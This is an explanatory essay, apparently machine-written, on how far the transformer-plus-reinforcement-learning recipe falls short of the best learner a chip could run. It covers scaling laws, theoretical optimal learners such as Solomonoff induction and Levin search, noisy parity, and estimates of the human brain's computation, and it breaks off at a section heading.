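# How far the transformer-plus-reinforcement-learning recipe is from the best learner a chip could run

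## What the question asks and how a gap can be measured

Algorithmic headroom is the improvement that better methods could still bring to AI systems on existing chips. The strongest systems of 2026 share one basic recipe. A developer pretrains a transformer, a kind of neural network, to predict a huge body of data, then trains it further by reinforcement learning, in which the network attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. This recipe works very well, but nobody has shown whether it is close to the best use of a chip.

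The question has two parts, which are how much more capability the same chips would yield under a better learning method and how quickly that gap could close. A large gap might close over decades of small steps or within a few months. Answering either part requires a unit for the gap, and the choice of unit matters because the same pair of methods can differ by 17 percent on one measure and by a factor of a million on another.

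### How a current model comes about

An AI chip can be treated as a very fast calculator that multiplies and adds decimal numbers. One such operation is a FLOP, and people state the size of a training run in total FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. A standard laptop would need about 30 million years to perform 10^27 FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025), an article from the news outlet Transformer (no relation to the network). Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train.

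A neural network is a long formula containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A transformer takes text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's list, using weights that the network computes anew for every text. Another operation then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every possible next token. Nearly all of this computation is matrix multiplication, which is what the chips do fastest.

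In pretraining, a program feeds the network a stretch of text and checks how much probability the network gave to the token that came next. The program then works backwards through the layers to find the small change to each parameter that would have raised that probability, makes those changes, and repeats the process with the next stretch. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, estimate that this takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of parameters in use and D is the number of tokens processed. The 6 comes from roughly two operations per parameter per token on the way forward through the layers and four on the way back. A network of 12 billion parameters that reads 300 billion tokens therefore takes about 2 × 10^22 FLOP to pretrain.

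Pretraining improves a model by lowering its loss, also called log-perplexity. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the true next token, measured on text that the developer kept out of training. A loss of 0.9 means that the true token typically got a probability of about 41 percent. Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, describes pretraining as training a compressor, which is the same thing as a predictor because the more probability a model gives to the next token, the fewer bits it takes to store that token.

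No model can eliminate all of its loss, because text is partly unpredictable. A model can't predict, for instance, which of two equally good words a writer will pick. The loss caused by this unpredictability is the loss floor, and any loss above it is the model's reducible loss.

The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the network writes many attempts at a task, such as a program or a solution to a physics problem. A grader scores them, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful assistants, and pretraining loss does not depend on it.

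So loss measures only half the recipe. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain. Faisal reports that GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than either and scored 137. The scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that pools many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out a method of this type, which puts each model's capability and each test's difficulty on a single scale, so that two models can be compared even if they have no test in common. The scale has no natural unit, so a score of 149 is better than 127 but doesn't mean 17 percent more intelligence.

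### What counts as the best learner

Of all the programs that could run on a given chip, in a given time and with a given supply of data, the best learner is the one that ends up with the highest capability. "Data" here includes experience, meaning any tasks the program may try and get scores on. The best learner need not be a transformer, or even a neural network.

The comparison has to rule out two trivial ways to win. A program could contain the finished parameters of an excellent model and reach top capability almost immediately without learning anything, so it has to start without a large store of ready-made knowledge. Capability also has to mean performance over a wide range of tasks that the programmer did not know in advance, because a chess engine would win if chess were the whole test.

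The definition holds the hardware fixed because faster chips would make the current recipe better too, and that is a separate source of progress.

### Compute, capability and data

The gap is usually stated as a compute saving, meaning how much less compute the better method needs to reach the same capability. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes algorithmic progress in these terms. The compute-equivalent gain is the number of times more compute the old method would need to match the new one. As Josephson (2025) defines it in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a gain of 2 means the same loss for half the compute. Effective compute is the physical compute multiplied by this gain. For example, a run of 10^25 FLOP with a method five times as efficient as last year's has an effective compute of 5 × 10^25 FLOP, measured against last year's method.

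This number is convenient, but it changes with how it is measured. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that the gain depends strongly on the size of the runs and on which older method serves as the reference, so a single method can have many gains. The gain also depends on what the comparison holds fixed. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the compute needed to reach a given level of pretraining performance halves about every eight months, which is close to a threefold saving a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) held a score on capability tests fixed instead, included gains from reinforcement learning, and estimated a saving of 16 to 60 times a year for a later period.

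The gap can also be measured as a capability gain at fixed compute, meaning how much better a model the best learner would produce from the same number of FLOP. This is closer to what most people want to know, but capability still has no natural unit. To judge whether a rise of 20 points on an index is large, one has to look at what models at each level can do.

The gap in data is how much less text or practice the better learner needs to reach the same skill. Some limits on this gap have nothing to do with chips. Zhao and Ren study a model in which each fact or pattern appears with some probability q per example, so the chance of seeing it at least once in D examples is about 1 − e^(−Dq). For a pattern that appears once in a billion examples, that chance is 63 percent after a billion examples and 10 percent after a hundred million. Even though their model generously assumes that one sighting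 is enough to learn the pattern, the learner still has to wait for that sighting. A better learner could sometimes infer the pattern from other things it has seen, but it could not infer an arbitrary fact like a phone number.

A method can be close to the limit on one of these measures and far from it on another. A program that stores every example in a table and looks up answers uses almost no compute per example, and it would be hard to beat at reciting what it has seen. But it has to see nearly every case, so it uses data about as inefficiently as possible. Solomonoff induction is at the other extreme. It is a mathematical scheme that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives the most weight to the shortest ones. It learns an enormous amount from little data, but no computer can run it because there are infinitely many programs to consider.

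Real methods trade the same things off, less wildly. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, studied what happens when several separately trained language models pool their predictions. The pooled prediction has a lower loss than the average member, by an amount that depends on how much the members disagree. Two models trained on the same text thus get more out of that text than one does, at twice the compute. Measured by data the pair is an improvement. Whether it is one in compute depends on what else the second half of the budget could have bought. (For large enough models, they find, pooling starts to compete with building one bigger network.)

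### Training, running and keeping the chip busy

A measure of the gap should separate the compute used once to train a model from the compute used to run it for every answer. Running needs only the forward half of the arithmetic, but the total adds up across many answers. Transformer cites an estimate that 44 percent of OpenAI's compute went on running models. A better method might reduce either kind of compute, or reduce one and increase the other. Reasoning models like o3 write a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, which makes them far more capable but uses far more compute per answer, and Pachocki notes that this does nothing to lower the loss. A comparison at equal training compute would leave out the extra compute needed to run them. Training and running are harder to separate in reinforcement learning, because much of that training consists of running the model to produce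 attempts.

A better method is also different from higher chip utilisation, which is the share of a chip's top speed that a program actually achieves. Utilisation is usually well under 100 percent because the chip spends time waiting for numbers from memory. According to leaked data cited by Transformer, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. The A100's top speed is about 312 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster could have done at most about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. If the chips averaged a third of their top speed, the run did about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

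Some well-known advances work mostly on this side. FlashAttention performs the same attention arithmetic in an order that moves less data. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay that sorts advances by type, uses long texts as an example. The original transformer could handle them in principle, but beyond a fairly short length it needed so much memory that utilisation on a real chip would fall towards zero. Later attention designs reduced the memory needed.

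The distinction matters for headroom because utilisation has a ceiling. A run at one third of the chip's top speed can gain at most a factor of three from fuller use of the chip, though this ceiling can rise somewhat because chips run faster on shorter, less exact numbers. Learning methods have no comparable ceiling on a specification sheet. Many published comparisons combine gains from utilisation and learning methods. For example, Josephson compares the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, which took 2.788 million chip-hours, with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million hours on more powerful chips. Josephson attributes this elevenfold difference to a design in which only part of the network works on each token, a form of attention that needs less memory, and less exact arithmetic where exactness matters little. The last two are largely about the chip, so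 the difference would not be the same if measured in FLOP.

### The scaling law

The link between compute and loss is surprisingly regular. Over a wide range, and within one family of models, it follows a curve called a scaling law:

L = floor + B × C^(−a)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. B and the exponent a are constants that researchers fit to measured runs. The term B × C^(−a) is the reducible loss. Shrinking it to a fraction r of its present size takes r^(−1/a) times as much compute.

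As a made-up example, suppose the floor is 0.60, the reducible loss is 0.30 and the exponent a is 0.05, so 1/a is 20. Cutting the reducible loss by 10 percent, from 0.30 to 0.27, takes about 8 times the compute (0.9^(−20)). Halving it takes about a million times the compute (2^20) and lowers the total loss by 17 percent, from 0.90 to 0.75.

Everything hangs on the exponent:

| Exponent a (illustrative) | Compute to cut reducible loss by 10% | Compute to halve it |
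|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.2 times | about 1,000,000 times |
| 0.10 | 2.9 times | 1,000 times |
| 0.33 | 1.4 times | 8 times |

An exponent of 0.05 is at the low end. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted exponents of 0.19 to 0.31 across families of public models, and *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) found values close to one third. But Ravanbakhsh and colleagues varied the number of parameters, and the one-third law describes how loss falls as a model of fixed size continues training, so neither result gives an exponent in compute. If a developer splits extra compute evenly between parameters and tokens, so that each grows as the square root of compute, an exponent of 0.2 in parameters becomes 0.1 in compute.

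If we plot loss against compute for two methods and use loss as a stand-in for capability, the capability gain is the vertical distance between their curves and the compute saving is the horizontal distance. Where the curves are nearly flat, a small vertical distance corresponds to a huge horizontal one. Claiming that a better method would be worth six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of compute can therefore be equivalent to claiming that it would halve the reducible loss, or it can be a vastly stronger claim, depending on the scaling exponent a.

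The formula also separates the ways a method can improve. If a new method lowers B to B′ and leaves the exponent unchanged, its compute-equivalent gain is (B/B′)^(1/a) at every scale. If it raises the exponent instead, the gain is scale-dependent and grows with the size of the run. No method can lower the floor, because it is a property of the data. The floor can fall only if the model is given more information, such as who wrote the text and why.

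The floor on loss is also unknown. Researchers estimate it by extending the fitted curve far past the largest training run, and the estimates are imprecise. On recent web text, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues put it at 0.317 per byte, with a range of 0.260 to 0.334. A model with a loss of 0.40 per byte would therefore have between 0.066 and 0.140 left to gain, a difference of about a factor of two. Pachocki adds that as models approach the floor, loss will appear to improve more slowly, while each small improvement will bring a larger gain in ability.

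Losses are also hard to compare between companies because they depend on the test text and on how each developer cuts text into tokens, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 model directly with OpenAI's only because it had the same test set and the same tokens. Loss per byte of raw text doesn't depend on how the text is cut into tokens, but it still depends on the test text.

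A scaling law is a fit to measured runs and isn't guaranteed to hold outside their range. Zhao and Ren show how the effect of an error in the exponent grows with distance from those runs. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, calls the law a local empirical model. The curve itself can also move if the training method or the data changes. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's losses have lately fallen about seven times faster than in 2022–2025.

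### Best compared with what?

Nobody can identify the best learner directly, so people measure the recipe's distance from a stand-in. The three common stand-ins give very different answers.

The most demanding standard of comparison is a theoretical ideal. For prediction, this is the best possible predictor, and *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) shows that its loss is exactly the loss floor. The gap to this ideal is finite in loss, where it equals the reducible loss, but infinite in compute, because under the scaling law no finite amount of compute brings the reducible loss to zero. The ideal has no limit on its computation, so no program on any chip could close the whole gap.

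The human brain, by contrast, is a physical object with limited computing power. It learns to talk, reason and do research from far less text than a language model reads, which is evidence that learners with much better data efficiency are possible. But the brain is a product of evolution, and there is no reason to think it is the best possible learner. It also doesn't run on a chip, so comparing its compute with the recipe's requires choosing a FLOP equivalent for the brain, and the size of the gap depends on that choice. The recipe could be far behind the brain on data efficiency but equal to it, or even ahead, on compute.

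The most modest way to measure the gap is to compare the current method with the next better one somebody finds. This gives the smallest distance and the only one people can measure directly, though always after the fact. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, volunteers train a small language model to the same standard on the same hardware, and only the training approach may change. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup in 82 steps. So on that small task, the gap between the method in use in May 2024 and the best possible one was at least 33-fold, counting both better learning and fuller use of the chips. Nobody could have proved this at the time, and how much of a gap remains is just as unclear now.

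## What theory says about the best possible learner

Theorists have proved that several learners are optimal, each in at least one precise sense. The best known is Solomonoff induction, the scheme from the previous section that considers every program that could have produced the data. Others give up some of its power so that a computer can run them. The proofs don't give a usable estimate of how much more a chip could do.

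### Solomonoff induction

Take a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it random bits by tossing a coin for each one. A particular program of 20 bits comes up with probability 2^(−20), about one in a million. The chance that the computer prints something beginning with the data x is therefore

M(x) = sum of 2^(−length of p), over all programs p whose output begins with x

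*Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) calls M the Solomonoff prior. The predicted probability that the next bit after x is 1 is M(x followed by 1) divided by M(x). Short programs dominate the sum, so the prediction favours simple explanations, but longer programs keep some weight and count for more when the short ones fail to reproduce the data.

The guarantee follows almost directly from the formula. Suppose the true source of the data has a description L bits long. M includes that source with a weight of about 2^(−L), so M gives any data at least 2^(−L) times the probability that the true source gives it. Solomonoff induction's total loss, measured in bits over all the data it will ever see, is therefore at most about L more than that of a predictor that had the true source from the start. For sequences with no randomness, *Nonparametric General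 Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows similarly that the number of wrong predictions is at most the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

If the source of a body of text could be described in one gigabyte, or 8 billion bits, the ideal learner's average excess loss over a trillion tokens would be at most 0.008 bits per token. By contrast, if a model's excess loss per token shrinks as a power of the amount of text with an exponent below 1, its total excess loss grows without limit, so the ideal learner is much more data-efficient than such a model.

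But no program can compute M exactly, because that would require knowing which programs ever print x, and no general method can tell whether a running program eventually will. A computer can approach M from below by running more programs for longer, but it can't determine how close it is. Nobody knows L for human text either, and no program can compute shortest descriptions in general.

L also depends on the choice of universal computer. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that for any string, however complicated, someone could design a universal computer on which its complexity is 1 bit. Such a computer has the answer built in, like the programs that the previous section excluded. The effect on prediction is limited, because switching computers adds at most a fixed number of mistakes.

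For agents that act, the damage from a bad choice of universal computer has no such limit. AIXI extends Solomonoff induction to an agent that chooses actions to collect reward, which makes it the natural ideal for the reinforcement-learning half of the recipe. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that changing the universal computer can push AIXI's score on a formal measure of intelligence close to the minimum, and any computable policy's score close to the maximum. A bad starting bias can keep the agent from exploring, so it never finds the evidence that would correct the bias. Reinforcement learning therefore lacks even an uncomputable ideal that everyone could agree to use as a benchmark.

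### Ideals that a computer can run

One fix is to penalise slow programs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, divide each program's weight by its running time. Their predictor is computable. On any non-random sequence that a program can generate in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of the length), its number of errors grows only logarithmically with the length. But its own running time is doubly exponential, and a function like 2^(2^n) passes 10^300 at n = 10.

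Levin search, named after Leonid Levin, works on problems whose answers are easy to check. It runs all programs side by side and gives a program of length l bits a fraction 2^(−l) of the time. If some l-bit program p solves the problem, the search takes at most 2^l times as long as running p and checking its answer, even if nobody knows p in advance. The factor 2^l doesn't grow with the size of the problem, so theorists call the search optimal up to a constant factor.

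On a real chip, that constant limits the search to very short programs. Suppose the budget is 10^27 operations, enough for a very large training run, and the program we hope to find needs only 10^12 steps. Then 2^l can be at most 10^15, so l is at most about 50 bits, or six bytes. Even if a program that trains a transformer fit in one kilobyte, the constant would be 2^8000, a number with about 2,400 digits.

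Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gets rid of most of the multiplicative factor. Hutter's algorithm spends 10 percent of its time listing mathematical proofs and looking for proofs that some program p solves the given problem within some time bound t_p. It spends another 10 percent working out those time bounds for the input at hand, and the remaining 80 percent running whichever program has the lowest bound so far. For every such p, the total time is at most

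5 × t_p + d_p × (time to compute t_p) + c_p

The factor of 5 is famous because it means the algorithm is asymptotically only five times slower than the fastest program that anyone could prove correct. But the constant c_p is at least on the order of 2^(length of the proof). For a 1,000-bit proof, which is about 125 characters and far shorter than realistic correctness proofs, c_p exceeds 10^300 steps. A chip that had performed 10^15 operations a second since the Big Bang would have done about 4 × 10^32. Hutter calls the bounds "tremendous" and offers the result partly as a warning about how much a constant can hide. *The New AI* similarly argues that, for both searches, an additive constant is generally preferable to a multiplicative one, but either can make the method infeasible.

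The theorem also requires a formal specification of the problem, and "become a useful assistant" doesn't have one. *Turing-Universal Learners with Optimal Scaling Laws* (Nakkiran, 2021) avoids this requirement by judging learning programs on data. Given n examples, the universal learner takes the first log n programs in a fixed list, trains each on 99 percent of the examples under a time limit, tests the results on the remaining 1 percent, and keeps the best. For large enough n, it matches the scaling exponent of the best learner within that time limit, provided the exponent is below 1/2. Nakkiran writes that "algorithm design is a solved problem" if learners are judged only by their exponents.

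But the method tries a learning program b bits long only when the number of examples, n, reaches about 2^(2^b). For a one-byte program, that is about 10^77 examples. Nakkiran says the method is useless in practice and presents it as an example of how little asymptotic results can mean.

All these constants measure how much computation it takes to find a good program without knowing where to look. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) proves that if past data shorten the description of a solution by D bits, universal search finds it 2^D times faster, so 30 bits speed it up about a billionfold. Pretraining can be seen as a way to acquire such bits. A better learner would then acquire more of them per FLOP, but no theorem gives the minimum number of FLOPs needed per bit.

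### Limits that apply to every learner

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learner is better than any other when performance is averaged over all logically possible problems. Suppose a learner has seen labels for a hundred pictures. Of all the possible ways to label the rest, half label the next picture "cat" and half label it "not cat", so on average no method beats a coin toss. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that nearly all of these labelings are pure noise, whereas real problems have a lot of structure in common, and neural networks' biases suit that structure well. Nakkiran adds that the theorems show only that every learner has some bad problem at every sample size, so a single learner could still do well on each problem given enough data. The theorems therefore don't limit how much learners can improve on text, code or science.

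Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proves a limit that does apply to predictable worlds. Any program that can learn to predict every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. The proof constructs a sequence for any given predictor by running it and, at each step, outputting the opposite of its prediction. The predictor gets every term wrong, yet the sequence's description is only slightly longer than the predictor's own. A simple predictor therefore always fails on some simple sequence, even with unlimited time and data.

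This rules out a short, elegant formula that predicts everything. It's only a limited obstacle for AI, because a short training program can produce a complex network with billions of parameters by absorbing complexity from its data. The sequences in the proof are also unusual, since generating one requires running the predictor it defeats. Legg's further result, that Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a full mathematical analysis of powerful predictors beyond a moderate level of complexity, may matter more. It gives some reason to doubt that anyone will ever prove a large learner near-optimal.

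The most practical limits come from problems that seem hard for every efficient program. The standard example is learning parity with noise. Someone picks a secret set of positions in a string of n bits. Each example is a random string plus a label, which is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones in the secret positions and 0 otherwise. If the secret positions are the second and the fifth, 01001 gets the label 0 and 01000 gets the label 1. The learner has to find the secret positions.

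With clean labels, this is easy. Each example is a linear equation modulo 2, and slightly more than n examples determine the answer. Solving the equations by Gaussian elimination takes on the order of n³ steps, or roughly a billion for n = 1,000.

If each label is flipped with a probability of 10 percent, about 2,000 examples still contain enough information to identify a 1,000-bit secret, and a learner with unlimited time could find it by testing all 2^1000 candidates. Gaussian elimination fails because it adds equations together, and each equation may contain an error. A sum of t equations keeps only 0.8^t of the original signal, which is about 2 × 10^(−10) at t = 100.

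Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026), in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, explain the cleverest known way around this, an algorithm that Blum, Kalai and Wasserman published in 2003. It collects many equations, sorts them into buckets that agree on a block of positions, and adds equations within each bucket so that the block cancels. After a few rounds, each sum involves only about √n equations. For n = 1,000 that is 32 equations and a remaining signal of 0.0008, which a majority vote over many such sums can detect. The algorithm needs about 2^(n/log n) examples and a similar amount of time. Ignoring constants, that is 10^30 for n = 1,000, which is far less than 2^1000 but still a thousand times a 10^27 FLOP run. Nobody has improved the growth rate in more than twenty years.

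Noisy parity shows that a chip may never be able to close the whole gap between real learners and the ideal one. Solomonoff induction would find the secret from a few thousand examples. Cryptographers also use the problem to build pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short seed into a long stream that looks random to every efficient observer. Solomonoff induction would start predicting such a stream correctly after roughly as many mistakes as the seed has bits. For text that contains such material, the lowest loss a chip could reach is above the loss floor. Nobody knows how much of ordinary text behaves this way, though encrypted data and passwords are clear cases.

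All of this assumes that noisy parity is hard, which nobody has proved. Evidence of hardness from restricted families of algorithms can also be misleading. Kothari and colleagues prove that a powerful general technique called sum-of-squares needs what theorists usually interpret as exponential time on a version of the problem, but their own algorithm, based on the bucket method, is faster.

Theorists revised a closely related belief about growth rates in late 2026, when unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm for some structured versions of learning with errors, a relative of noisy parity that uses larger numbers in place of bits. According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, the algorithm's running time is quasi-polynomial (slightly worse than polynomial) under a certain scaling of the parameters. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'*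 (2026) reports that Anthropic lowered its long-term confidence in the structured versions and raised it in the unstructured ones. At real key sizes the new method is much slower than existing attacks, and NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) adds that running it would take a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains. The discovery therefore changes nothing for machines that anyone could build.

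### What gradient descent can learn in principle

Pretraining uses gradient descent, which trains a neural network through small corrections to its parameters. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) shows that gradient descent can learn anything other efficient algorithms can learn, if the network sees one example at a time. For any learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time on polynomially many examples, Abbe and Sandon construct a network of polynomial size whose training reaches almost the same accuracy. The network's starting parameters don't depend on the function it has to learn.

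Abbe and Sandon prove that learning fails even on clean parities when each correction averages over all possible examples. With a polynomial-size network, fewer than 2^(n/10) steps and a tiny amount of noise in the corrections, accuracy stays within 2^(−n/10) of a coin toss for large n. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the average correction is almost the same whatever the secret is, and the noise hides the remaining difference. Averaging destroys information that single examples carry. Real training runs average over batches, which puts them somewhere between these cases.

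The positive result does not prove that the current recipe is nearly optimal. Its network starts from parameters built by hand so that the training updates carry out the steps of another algorithm, whereas developers normally start from random parameters. A polynomial running time can also be very wasteful, since n^20 steps comes to 10^40 at n = 100. If each simulated step takes one pass through a network of a million parameters, the network does at least a million times as much arithmetic as the algorithm it imitates. Abbe and Sandon note that a single starting point could work for every problem learnable within a given computational bound, by emulating a meta-algorithm that learns them all. That would presumably bring back constants like those in Levin search.

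*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, 2022) reports experiments in which a variety of ordinary networks were trained on sparse parities, where only k of the n positions matter. On small instances, the networks succeeded after roughly n^O(k) steps, close to the known limit for algorithms that use only averages over examples. If the exponent is k itself, that is 10^10 steps for n = 100 and k = 5, while Gaussian elimination would need about 10^6. On clean data, gradient descent would therefore take at least 10,000 times as many steps as elimination. With noisy labels, elimination fails and this advantage disappears.

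### Transformers against a known optimum

Nobody can compute the best possible predictions for natural language, but it is sometimes possible for artificial data. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from random sources. Each sequence came from a source with newly drawn probabilities, and all the sources in a family shared some hidden structure. The transformer had to learn this structure from training, while the optimal predictor has it built in and infers the probabilities of the current sequence from the tokens so far. Feder and Urbanke computed the optimal predictions numerically.

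The simplest task was predicting tosses of a biased coin, after training in which the bias was always 0.2 or 0.8. Over 256 tosses, knowing this saved the optimal predictor 2.290 bits and the transformer 2.293, a difference well within the measurement error. In a harder task, each of 16 token labels stood for a hidden pair of independent components, and the assignment of labels to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, the optimal predictor's loss was 0.038 bits above that of a predictor with the true probabilities. The gap was 0.134 to 0.143 bits for two-layer transformers, no better than for a method that ignores the hidden pairs, and 0.040 bits for eight-layer transformers with more training.

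Transformers still matched the optimal predictor when Feder and Urbanke tested them on data that differed from their training data. They trained the transformers on a source whose tokens were pairs under a fixed labelling, then scrambled the labels in the test. The optimal predictor, which still relied on the old labelling, had an excess loss of 2.299 bits, and the transformer had 2.309. A network that had only memorised typical sequences would be unlikely to have almost the same excess loss.

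*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes an experiment in which large transformers made optimal predictions for mixtures of bell curves. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), large transformers also predicted a class of random sequences optimally, but so did large LSTMs, an older type of network.

These results are good evidence that a trained transformer can use its context almost perfectly when the hidden structure is simple and training data is plentiful, but they are little evidence about how efficient the training was. The optimal predictor was given the family in advance, while on the hardest tasks the transformers needed four times as many training sequences, as well as more layers, to close most of the gap. A better learner might have found the same structure from a small fraction of those sequences, and these experiments would not show it.

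### Two arguments that prove too much

Theory describes learners that are far better than the current recipe, but that doesn't show how much room there is for better algorithms on a real chip. Even the best program a chip could run would fall far behind Solomonoff induction on noisy parity and would fail to predict a good pseudorandom stream. The recipe's distance from the ideal would look much the same whether the recipe was within a factor of two of the best feasible learner or a factor of a million away.

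Theory shows room for improvement where another method is known to solve the problem with a feasible amount of computation, as Gaussian elimination does for noiseless parities. This example is narrow, and current models can get around the limitation by writing and running an elimination program instead of learning the parity in their parameters.

Properties of the data may limit how fast any learner can improve, but that wouldn't show that transformers have reached the limit. In classical statistics, the best achievable error often falls as n^(−α), where n is the number of examples and α depends on properties of the data, such as how smoothly the answer varies with the input. If language has an exponent of this kind and transformers have already reached it, better methods can't improve the exponent. Nakkiran's theorem shows that there is a best exponent for given data and a given time limit,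 but it doesn't imply that any particular method reaches it. On clean parities of k bits, elimination needs about k examples, while averaged gradient descent makes no progress in 2^(k/10) steps on the same data. The best exponent can also change with the time limit, so the data alone don't determine it.

Even if the exponent in the scaling law were fixed, a better method could improve a lot on current ones by lowering the constant B. If the exponent is small, even a modest cut in B has the same effect as using several times the compute.

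## The human brain as a yardstick

The theorists' perfect learners can't run on any chip, but the human brain runs on about 20 watts and takes roughly twenty years to turn a newborn into someone who can hold down a job. If we knew how much computation that takes, we would have one amount that is enough for general intelligence, and we could compare it with the computation used in a large training run. Estimates of the brain's computation are so uncertain that the gap could be almost nothing or several orders of magnitude. Estimates of the data are much firmer, and they indicate that the brain learns from about 100,000 times less.

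### How much computing a brain does

Most people start from the estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second in Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy that drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and gave under a 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

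The estimate depends mainly on a count of signals. The brain has about 10^11 neurons, which send each other electrical pulses across 10^14 to 10^15 connections called synapses. At the rates Carlsmith finds most plausible, a neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals cross synapses every second. Modelling the effect of one signal on the receiving neuron might take a single FLOP, and Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the process is more complicated. That gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. The compute needed for learning, the lasting changes that experience makes to synapses, matters most for a comparison with training runs, but it is one of the less certain parts of the estimate. Carlsmith guesses that it fits within the same range, partly because those changes happen slowly.

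Another approach starts with a part of the nervous system that computers can already imitate and scales up to the whole brain, but its estimates vary much more. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the retina does about 10^9 calculations per second, which implies 10^12 to 10^15 for the whole brain. Neural networks that predict the firing of retinal cells need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second, which implies 10^16 to 10^20. The two retina estimates differ by a factor of at least 10,000. Physics also sets an upper limit, since erasing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy and the brain has a limited energy supply. Carlsmith thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed that limit, but doesn't consider the argument conclusive.

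Even a perfect estimate of the brain's computation would leave the minimum needed to match it unknown. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of his longer report, Carlsmith compares making such an estimate to planning a bridge by counting the bricks in the only bridge in town. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but the builder still doesn't know how few would do.

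### From a second to a lifetime

Eighteen years is 5.7 × 10^8 seconds, which can be rounded up to 10^9 because the other numbers are much rougher. At 10^15 FLOP per second, that gives 10^24 FLOP for learning to adulthood. Carlsmith's main range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP.

Nvidia's H100 chip does roughly 10^15 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, which matches the central estimate for the brain. It would therefore need the same 32 years at top speed to do 10^24 FLOP. According to Epoch AI, the data centre that Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At top speed, it could do a lifetime's worth of computation in 24 minutes.

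A single chip can match the brain's arithmetic speed but not its memory. Jacob Cannell points out in the essay *Brain Efficiency* that a 2021 graphics chip has enough arithmetic to run a brain-sized network at the brain's own speed, but less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold it. About a thousand chips could hold the network, and together they would have enough arithmetic to run a thousand copies at once.

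The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 lifetimes. This may overstate how much compute a good model needs, because evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, according to the publication Transformer. Anthropic's figure for most of its 2026 Claude models is under 10^26 FLOP, or under 100 lifetimes, and it includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN (2026) notes in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform*. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the figure does not rule out that Anthropic's strongest models of the year used more.

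These totals cover only the final training run. Developers also use a great deal of compute on experiments beforehand, which Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explicitly excludes. For several models whose developers disclose little, Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* estimates compute from benchmark scores. These estimates can't be used to judge efficiency, because they already assume a normal efficiency.

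### The estimate of thirteen orders of magnitude

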